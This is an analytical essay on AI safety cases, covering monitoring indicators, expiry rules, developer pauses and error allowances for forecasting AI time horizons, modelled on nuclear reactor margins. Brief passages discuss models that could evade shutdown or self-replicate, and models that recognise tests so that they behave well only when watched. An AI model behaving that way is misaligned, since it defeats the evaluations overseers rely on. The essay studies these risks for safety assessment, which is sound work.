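A dynamic safety case ties claims to indicators that somebody monitors. For example, if a claim rests on users being unable to raise a model's horizon by more than half, the indicator might be the largest increase that outside testers have achieved. When that increase exceeds the limit, the system marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim higher in the tree that depends on it. People can then see which conclusions are no longer supported without rereading the whole case.

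Lee and colleagues propose three pieces of software to support this. A builder would update the case after each round of design or testing and keep risks, controls and results linked. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a validator to check that the case is complete and the evidence authentic. A registry would store the approved versions. Lee and colleagues think AI needs this more than older technologies do because many organisations build on models that another company can change without notice, so they cannot freeze the system they have assessed. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it offers little evidence about forecasts for frontier models.

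Two of the three assumptions in the rewritten claim above would suit this kind of monitoring well, since elicitation and the speed of progress are both measured regularly. The third would not, because nobody can take a daily reading of whether a 15-hour model could replicate on its own. Its indicator would stay at the safe value until somebody ran the right test. A dashboard can therefore make a case look better supported than it is, because the claims that are easiest to monitor get the most attention.

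Automatic updating can also hide a bad forecast. If the software replaces a predicted horizon of 6 hours with a measured 11 hours and recalculates, the new case may look consistent. The original forecast has to stay visible so that readers can see it was wrong by nearly a factor of two.

### When the case should expire

A validity period can end on a date or when a model reaches a measured level of ability. In 2025, METR switched from an ability limit to a date, allowing six months instead of one more large improvement.

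With a fixed date, everyone knows when the review is due, and it happens even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. But a fixed date allows too much time when progress speeds up. With a doubling time of four months, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to about 7 hours 40 minutes in six months. With a doubling time of two months, it would have reached more than 21 hours before the case expired, exceeding the 20 hours that METR's argument allowed for.

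A change of that size is realistic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in late 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from the help of AI itself. If a company had chosen six-month validity periods before that increase, each period would now cover about a year's worth of progress at the old speed.

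A case that expires at a measured ability adjusts for this. If progress doubles in speed, the case expires in half the time. But the developer then depends on a measurement that may come late, since evaluators might test a model only before release, after staff have been using it for months. The test may also be saturated. METR's suite in 2025 had few long tasks, so a rule that expired at 20 hours would have relied on the suite where it was weakest. Limits based on perplexity, which OpenAI has since proposed, would avoid this saturation but have their own problems as a measure of danger.

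Westover raises two further problems with waiting for a dangerous level. A company that must stop when its models misbehave has less reason to release them or to run tests in which they might misbehave, so the public may learn less about what they can do. Nobody knows when the stop will come, so it may surprise other companies and governments and leave too little time to coordinate. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

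The simple remedy is to set both a date and a limit on measured ability, and let the case expire at whichever is reached first, as the rewritten claim does. The date protects against a measure that stops working without anyone noticing, and the ability limit protects against progress that speeds up. The remedy works less well if both problems occur together, as they might if a new training method sped up progress and also produced abilities that the old tests do not register. OpenAI's training for compaction was a mild example, because METR could not be sure that its test setup made full use of it.

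A limit on inputs gives some protection. A developer could let the safety case lapse whenever it plans to use a substantially different training method or more than a stated amount of computing power. Staff know about such plans before training starts, so they do not have to wait for a test result. The limit depends on the developer recognising which changes matter, but that is probably easier than measuring their effects afterwards.

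### Making the next step wait

Waiting for safeguards, as OpenAI did in August 2026, removes the need to forecast when they will be ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a similar step on 30 November, in a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

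Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay past January if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than a hundred others. In Dewar's terms, moving the staff is a shaping action, because it makes the safeguards more likely to be ready, and the option to extend is a hedge in case they are not.

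This is better than a fixed date, because the safeguards can be late without the safety argument failing. But the announcement sets no measurable standard for ending the delay, and Anthropic judges its own progress. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the safeguards met a standard or the company decided not to wait any longer. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using the announcement to disguise a planned gap would be so egregious that an insider would probably speak out.

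The same problem affects a broader promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would find out if it could not. The promise does not specify what would trigger a stop, so to make it checkable, Anthropic would have to name some results that would change its mind.

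It is also unclear how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues while pretraining waits, so later models are delayed only slightly. Anthropic had also promised to try a 14-day waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress. His model's uncertainty is very wide, but it seems plausible that the waiting period would have the larger effect, because it affects the research itself.

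The pause can still be useful despite the small estimate. A safety case for the next model needs the security to be in place before there are weights to steal, and a six-week delay can achieve that even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The developer still needs an argument that its current models are safe during the wait. It also has to predict roughly what the next model will be like to know whether the safeguards it is waiting for will be sufficient.

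### Do conditional rules make forecasts unnecessary?

If a developer promises to have certain safeguards whenever a model reaches a certain ability, the timing might not seem to matter. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a similar rule, which would block the training or deployment of models past set thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Planning without a best guess about the future also has a respectable tradition. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, in which analysts run models hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan performs across many plausible futures. A good plan does reasonably well in most of them.

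The difficulty is that safeguards take time to build. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this as his reason for slowing down, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". A developer that starts work only when a model reaches the dangerous level has started too late, so it needs an earlier trigger. If horizons grow at a steady rate, the latest safe trigger is:

trigger level = failure level ÷ 2^(*w* / *d*)

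Here *w* is the warning time the developer needs, including any delay before the next test, and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose the argument fails at 20 hours and the developer needs six months' warning. If the doubling time is seven months, work on the safeguards has to start when a model reaches about 11 hours. The trigger falls to about 7 hours if the doubling time is four months, and to 2 hours 30 minutes if it is two months. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed that last trigger when METR tested it. The developer can't choose between these triggers without forecasting *d*. Testing the plan against many possible futures doesn't remove the need for a forecast, because somebody still has to decide whether a two-month doubling time is plausible enough to include.

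Conditional rules make forecasting easier because the developer only has to predict how fast models will improve over the warning time, not the year in which they become dangerous. Shortening the warning time helps further. If the developer is willing to stop instead of rushing to finish its safeguards, and can notice the problem and stop within a month, the same three doubling times give triggers of about 18, 17 and 14 hours, so an error in the forecast matters much less.

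This only helps if the developer will stop, so its hedges and its record of past pauses are relevant to the safety case. The later trigger also requires a test that can distinguish a 14-hour model from a 20-hour one.

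## What supports a forecast of AI capabilities

To set a trigger, a developer has to forecast how fast its models will improve. It can extend a past trend, ask experts, or work from a measurement taken during training.

None of these is enough to establish a safety case's conclusion, because the developer has to make three inferences: from past scores to a future score, from that score to real ability, and from that ability to the risk of harm. Evidence for one inference does little to support the others. For example, time horizons could keep doubling at the predicted rate for years without anyone learning whether a model with a 20-hour horizon can evade shutdown.

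### Extending a trend

METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and published doubling times for three windows. The last two columns below show what the new doubling times imply, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

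| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in six months | Horizon after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 1.9 times | about 5 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.6 times | about 7 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.2 times | about 11 hours |

Models would reach 20 hours in about 19 months on the slowest of the new trends and in a little over eight months on the fastest.

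We can't tell from the data which window is right for fitting the trend. A long window includes more models, but using it means assuming that progress has the same causes now as in the days of GPT-2. A short window avoids that assumption but leaves few models to fit. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and no range for the doubling time since 2024.

Starting the trend line in 2024 assumes that something changed around then, which is plausible because OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that December. But a forecaster who picks the starting date after seeing the data has a lot of freedom to get a faster or slower trend. A safety case should therefore show the trend over several time windows and explain which one it uses. For an upper bound, it should probably use the fastest defensible trend.

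The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because METR changed its tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but measure a slightly different trend.

The record of these extrapolations is short. In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since Kwa and colleagues' paper. The long-run doubling time of 207 days would have given 2.5-fold growth, and even the paper's faster estimate of 143 days would have given less than fourfold. A forecast based on the long-run trend would therefore have been too low by more than half within a year. The error might be smaller than it looks, because METR's interval for the best-scoring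 model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from under 2 hours to more than 21 on the old tasks.

A stricter check is to fit the line only to models released before some date and compare its predictions with the results of later models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, uses this check but warns that it cannot validate the line's future path.

The shape of the curve is another assumption. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it levels off. The good fit is therefore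 weak evidence of how long exponential growth will last.

Growth may already have sped up. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

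METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Readers can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule out this reading. If this is right, anyone extrapolating from public releases would have found out about the trend break late.

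### How well anyone knows the starting point

To forecast when models will reach a 20-hour time horizon, a developer needs both today's horizon and the doubling time, and today's horizon is the less certain of the two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

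If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

The problem gets worse near the top of the task suite. METR (2026) found in March that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its few failures on these easy tasks raised the estimate because they made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

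Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so a measurement of 20 hours would not be dependable.

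### Asking experts

A trend line doesn't show how likely the trend is to break. METR did not include this probability in its November 2025 assessment. The usual way to estimate it is to ask several people who know the field and combine their answers, for example by taking the median.

The chance that experts assign to a break in the trend can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose models have a 2.5% chance of passing the limit within six months if the trend continues. Suppose also that experts put the chance of a break in that period at 10%, and agree that a break would take models past the limit. The total chance is then about 12%, most of which comes from the experts' estimate.

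So it matters how well they forecast. Testing this requires forecasts that gave dates and probabilities for something that people later measured in the same way. Much of the evidence is looser. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes AI systems matching people on many new benchmarks much faster than expected, and quickly disproving prominent claims about what they could not do. This suggests that people tend to underestimate progress. But such examples don't show how confident anyone had been, and people are more likely to remember the benchmarks that AI systems matched early than the ones that lasted.

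According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration when it studied Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate was well above Greenblatt's forecast, although its widest range extended down to 1.3. This comparison covers only one forecaster and one quantity, and the forecast may not have referred to exactly what METR measured.

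Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the AI 2027 scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, but thezvi reads METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because Naam is looking at the length of real tasks and thezvi at the speed of improvement. If forecasters don't fix the measure beforehand, critics and supporters can each pick one that suits them.

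There is better evidence on how accurately people can estimate the length of a task. METR often has to estimate how long a task would take a skilled person, and it compared some of these estimates with timed attempts. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of METR's best figure for the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single person's timed attempt. The estimates were nearly as accurate as timing one person, but a factor of four is two doublings of task length, or about six months of progress at the pace since 2024.

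People are worse at judging how AI affects their own work. Infobae reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

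Developers can reasonably use experts in a safety case to estimate the probability of a trend break and to widen a bound, but they should be much more reluctant to use them to narrow one. Agreement among experts may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because experts who have all studied METR's chart are not fully independent sources. Forecasters with a scored record on similar questions are preferable to those who merely work closely with the technology.

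### Predicting from a training measure

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that the developer kept out of training. Developers usually report the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and, with natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

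This is an attractive basis for forecasts because a developer can track the number during pretraining, before anyone has turned the model into an agent and tested it on long tasks.

OpenAI published its own figures on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text is a fixed sample of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

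| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | a later, unnamed model | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that began resolving open problems. That increase looks small given how much more the later model could do.

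Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to attack their safety cases, before anyone uses one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit or a date.

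Perplexity has improved unevenly. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. A forecaster who drew a line through those two models would have predicted almost no improvement and missed the steep fall in 2026. Pachocki attributes that fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He thinks AI could conceivably produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, which would break the trend again.

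By Pachocki's own account, the link between score and ability has an even weaker record. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he matched abilities to scores afterwards, from a handful of models. The mathematics results did arrive when OpenAI upgraded to the model that scored 0.76, but thezvi objects that many things were improving at the same time, so the lower perplexity may not have been the cause.

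Pachocki expects new abilities from 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer can't base an inability argument on this forecast, but it does give them a reason to stop at 0.70 and check for new abilities.

### Why perplexity is hard to compare

A test of how well a model predicts code may be a poor measure of its general abilities. Pachocki concedes that this was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Companies also train on different mixtures of data, so the same test text may suit one company's models better than another's.

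Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a more mechanical problem, because different models use different ones. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one tokeniser splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the log-perplexities (the loss per token) are 0.8 and 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, that difference would look like several generations of progress. Taylor and McCoy proposed a benchmark that corrects for such differences. Another remedy is to divide the loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

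OpenAI itself changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi says the published curve may not correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Companies can avoid the problem by cooperating. Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and the same tokeniser to measure its MAI-2 Base model, and reported a score of 0.819. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief called the company's access to the text a special case.

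The most serious difficulty for a safety case is post-training, the work done after pretraining, which includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, but Lee gives their time horizons as 4 minutes and about 6 hours, roughly a ninetyfold difference. A limit on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score in 2023, might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

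Equal drops in log-perplexity also don't represent equal progress. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. Nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.50, but nearly two thirds if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

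Perplexity therefore seems most useful as an early trigger for retesting. A sharp drop indicates that the developer has a substantially better base model and that its old test results may no longer apply. An unchanged score provides very little information, so OpenAI would have to rely on the other evaluations it uses alongside perplexity to detect any capabilities that come from post-training.

### From a score to real ability

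Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's time horizon exactly. The developer still has to work out what a model with that score can do.

A model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds about 50% of the time on 2-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task, even within the test suite. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone who needs only the tasks in the first group, the model is much more dependable than the average suggests.

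A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's model assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced that line with a flexible curve *f*, estimated from the data:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × *f*(log *t*)

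Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, α is the AI's ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

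Nguyen and Fithian's result makes the 89-day doubling time look less secure, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The window since 2024 starts with models such as GPT-4o, whose horizon was about 6 minutes, so some of the fast growth may have come from crossing the flat stretch of the curve. Beyond 30 minutes the curve is close to a straight line, at least where there are enough tasks to tell, so the problem should be smaller for a forecast that runs from 3 hours to 20.

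Real work is a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks inside the company on their own. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of perhaps 2 or 3 hours. In March METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks. The two estimates cover different companies' models and different work, but the shorter horizon on real work is what METR's critics would expect.

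Naam also argues that real ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply, with the gap widening every month. His evidence concerns tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's other figures suggest faster growth. From March to October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23%, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. Unless researchers had started giving the agents easier work, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which at least keeps up with METR's original trend.

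Success rates vary widely around the averages. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Models seem particularly weak at judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

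This gives some support to METR's view that a 20-hour agent could not automate AI research. But a developer that relies on the gap is also forecasting how quickly models will get better at messy work, and needs separate evidence for that forecast.

### From ability to harm

Benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better method.

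In the original evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, that it was tested on. Other researchers then built a better scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the 5% would still have badly underestimated the danger.

This is compatible with Naam's complaint, which is about how reliably agents do ordinary work. An attacker may need only one success and can spend months finding a method, so a safety case against misuse should address the attacker's best result. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle establish that result for current models if they are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might have an advantage if they can use versions without safety training, or train a model further to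 bring out those abilities, but they lose much of it if somebody steals the weights.

The amount of harm also depends on factors that ability tests don't measure, such as who has access, how many people try, and how well the targets defend themselves. A model worse than a human expert could still be dangerous if it lets someone carry out an attack thousands of times at little cost. People may also fail to foresee some routes to harm. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people would miss.

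Harm that a model causes on its own is even harder to infer, because it depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Evaluators sometimes give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. They learn something important if it misbehaves, but a model that doesn't may simply have recognised the test. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as perplexity falls, and the main methods of checking their alignment to get worse. A developer could then forecast the next model's score more accurately while knowing less about what the model would do with its abilities.

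## How large an error allowance should be, and what doubt it leaves

Forecasts based on trend lines, expert estimates or perplexity can all be wrong, so they need an error allowance. Time horizons grow by doubling, so doublings are a convenient unit for the allowance. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2.7 hours is 2.89 doublings below METR's limit of 20 hours. If horizons double every four months, they should double 1.5 times in six months, which gives a forecast of about 7.6 hours. The remaining 1.4 doublings are the error allowance.

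### What the allowance has to cover

At least six kinds of error can use up the allowance. The sizes below are examples, some from METR's figures and some assumed.

| Error | Example | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | the true horizon is at the top of METR's interval, 5.83 hours | 1.1 |
| Under-elicited ability | evaluators run the model in a way that brings out about a third of its horizon | 1.4 |
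| Growth rate | horizons double every 89 days for six months, not every four months | 0.6 |
| Unreleased internal models | the developer's best model is two months ahead of the released one | 0.7 |
| Reaction time | the developer needs a month to notice a problem and stop | 0.3 |
| Trend break | a new training method changes the rate of progress | unknown |

METR saw a difference as large as the figure for under-elicitation in its own tests, so the figure is less pessimistic than it may look. In a rough comparison using OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the model's horizon was less than an hour. An evaluator who had only that scaffold would have reported that the model was much weaker, with no obvious way to notice the error.

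Reaction time is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with the forecast. It includes the wait until the next test, which can last months.

The five quantified errors add up to about 4 doublings, nearly three times the allowance. They are unlikely to all happen at once, so adding them up is probably too strict, but it's a useful place to start because it shows which errors matter most.

### From 2.7 hours to 20

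It helps to convert the doublings into time:

months left = doubling time × log₂(20 ÷ starting horizon) − internal lead

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Internal lead | Months until 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours | 7 months | none | 20 |
| 2.7 hours | 4 months | none | 11.6 |
| 2.7 hours | 89 days | none | 8.5 |
| 5.83 hours | 89 days | none | 5.2 |
| 5.83 hours | 89 days | 2 months | 3.2 |

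If METR's central estimate is right, a six-month safety case holds even at the fastest growth rate. At that rate, it fails if the true value was at the top of METR's interval, and fails sooner if OpenAI had a better model in-house. If the developer needs a month to react, it has to notice the problem within about two months.

METR could not have made the last three calculations in November 2025, because it did not publish the 89-day estimate until January 2026. These calculations show how much error the allowance might have had to cover, but they aren't a fair test of what METR should have assumed.

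The table also leaves out METR's most pessimistic variation, in which the top of the interval was 17.4 hours. At the fastest growth rate, a model with that horizon is 18 days from the limit, so if OpenAI's internal models were two months ahead, they would already have passed it. A developer that had to assume the worst about everything could not have made a safety case covering six months for this model, and perhaps not for any model since.

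METR's 97.5th percentile covered both errors jointly, which is less strict than stacking worst cases like this. If two independent quantities each have a 2.5% chance of exceeding their bounds, the chance that both do is about one in 1,600. A developer who assumes both is therefore guarding against a much rarer outcome than its stated 97.5% suggests. The developer needs to combine the errors in a way that matches the level of confidence it wants.

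### How reactor engineers combine errors

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for a similar problem, and decades of practice at making the projections it needs. Neutrons from a reactor's core gradually make its steel vessel brittle, and a brittle vessel can crack if it is cooled suddenly while under high pressure. Engineers measure brittleness with a reference temperature, which rises as the steel gets more brittle. They predict how brittle the steel will become, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts these predictions as part of the argument that the vessel will not fracture.

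The method appears in NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988):

projected temperature = initial temperature + expected rise + margin

margin = 2 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the initial temperature and σ₂ is that of the rise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the outcome has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the projection, which is close to METR's 2.5%.

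The rule in force today, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, sets σ₂ at 28°F for welds. When engineers must use a standard value for a weld's initial temperature, σ₁ is 17°F and the margin is about 66°F. Adding two standard deviations for each error would give 90°F, so combining them under the square root makes the margin 24°F smaller.

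That difference can decide whether a plant meets the limit. Suppose a weld contains 0.20% copper and 0.60% nickel, and has an initial temperature of 0°F. Neutrons are expected to raise that temperature by 207°F by the end of the plant's licence. Adding the margin gives about 272°F, just over the limit of 270°F for a weld that runs along the vessel's length. If the plant has good measurements from samples of the same steel kept inside the reactor, the rule halves σ₂ to 14°F. The margin then falls to 44°F and, if the expected rise stays the same, the projection falls to 251°F, which is below the limit.

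The margin doesn't have to cover a slow response, because the rule separately requires operators to act early. An operator whose projection exceeds the limit must first take reasonably practicable steps to reduce the neutron dose. If these aren't enough, it must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the date when the limit is projected to be exceeded.

The 1988 guide also treats unfavorable measurements more strictly than favorable ones. The operator should use measurements from the plant itself if they give a higher temperature than the general formula, but may use either the measurements or the formula if they give a lower one. A similar rule would suit AI developers. They could be required to adopt any new result that shortens the time to the limit, but allowed to ignore one that lengthens it.

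An error allowance can also be too large. The NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) added a second, less strict set of requirements because the analyses behind the existing ones were "unnecessarily conservative". The regulator based the change on updated methods of analysis. An AI developer that wants a smaller allowance should have to show comparable improvements in its analysis.

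### The same sum for time horizons

The reactor formula works for time horizons if the errors are expressed in doublings. Suppose the forecast for six months ahead is a time horizon of 7.6 hours. METR's measurement could be too low by 1.1 doublings at the 97.5% level. Suppose also that the 97.5% bound on growth is an 89-day doubling time, which adds 0.55 doublings. Adding the two errors gives 1.66 doublings and an upper bound of 24 hours. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 1.24 doublings and an upper bound of 18 hours.

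The 20-hour limit lies between the two bounds, so whether the safety case passes depends on how the developer combines the errors. If the errors are independent, the correct 97.5% bound is 18 hours. The true value would exceed the 24-hour bound only about once in 230 times. A developer may have good reasons to want that much protection, but it should say that it is using a 99.6% bound.

The safety case is still in doubt after allowing for a two-month internal lead. The forecast becomes 10.8 hours, because the best internal model has had eight months to improve, and the combined bound rises to about 27 hours. METR's bound was about half that, probably mostly because METR based its growth rate on several years of OpenAI's models.

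The square root also relies on the errors being independent. If evaluators have fallen behind in getting new models to show what they can do, they will underestimate both today's horizon and the growth rate. Errors with a shared cause add directly, so the stacked bound is then correct. A careful developer would group errors by cause, add them directly within each group, and use the square root only to combine the group totals.

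### Setting the allowance from past errors

The reactor margin is only as reliable as the standard deviations used to calculate it. The standard deviation of 28°F for welds came from comparing measurements at commercial reactors with the best formula researchers could find, so the margin reflects the size of the formula's past errors. According to the NRC, the scatter remained large despite extensive efforts to reduce it.

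A developer could set its allowance in the same way.

1. Collect every past forecast that covered about the same length of time, including the embarrassing ones.
2. For each, calculate the error as log₂(outcome ÷ forecast). An outcome twice as high as the forecast is an error of 1 doubling.
3. Find the error that only 2.5% of forecasts would exceed, and leave at least that much room.

The last step needs a lot of data. If past and future errors come from the same process, the chance that the next one will be larger than all *n* previous ones is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). To get this down to 2.5%, a developer needs 39 past errors. In November 2025, METR could have had only one from a completed six-month forecast, which would leave a 50% chance that the next error is larger.

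Assuming that errors are normally distributed lets a developer set the allowance with less data, but the fewer past errors there are, the more standard deviations the allowance must include. With many past errors, a 97.5% bound is about 2 standard deviations above the average error. With five it is about 3, and with three it is about 5. Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because one surprising model can make several of them wrong together.

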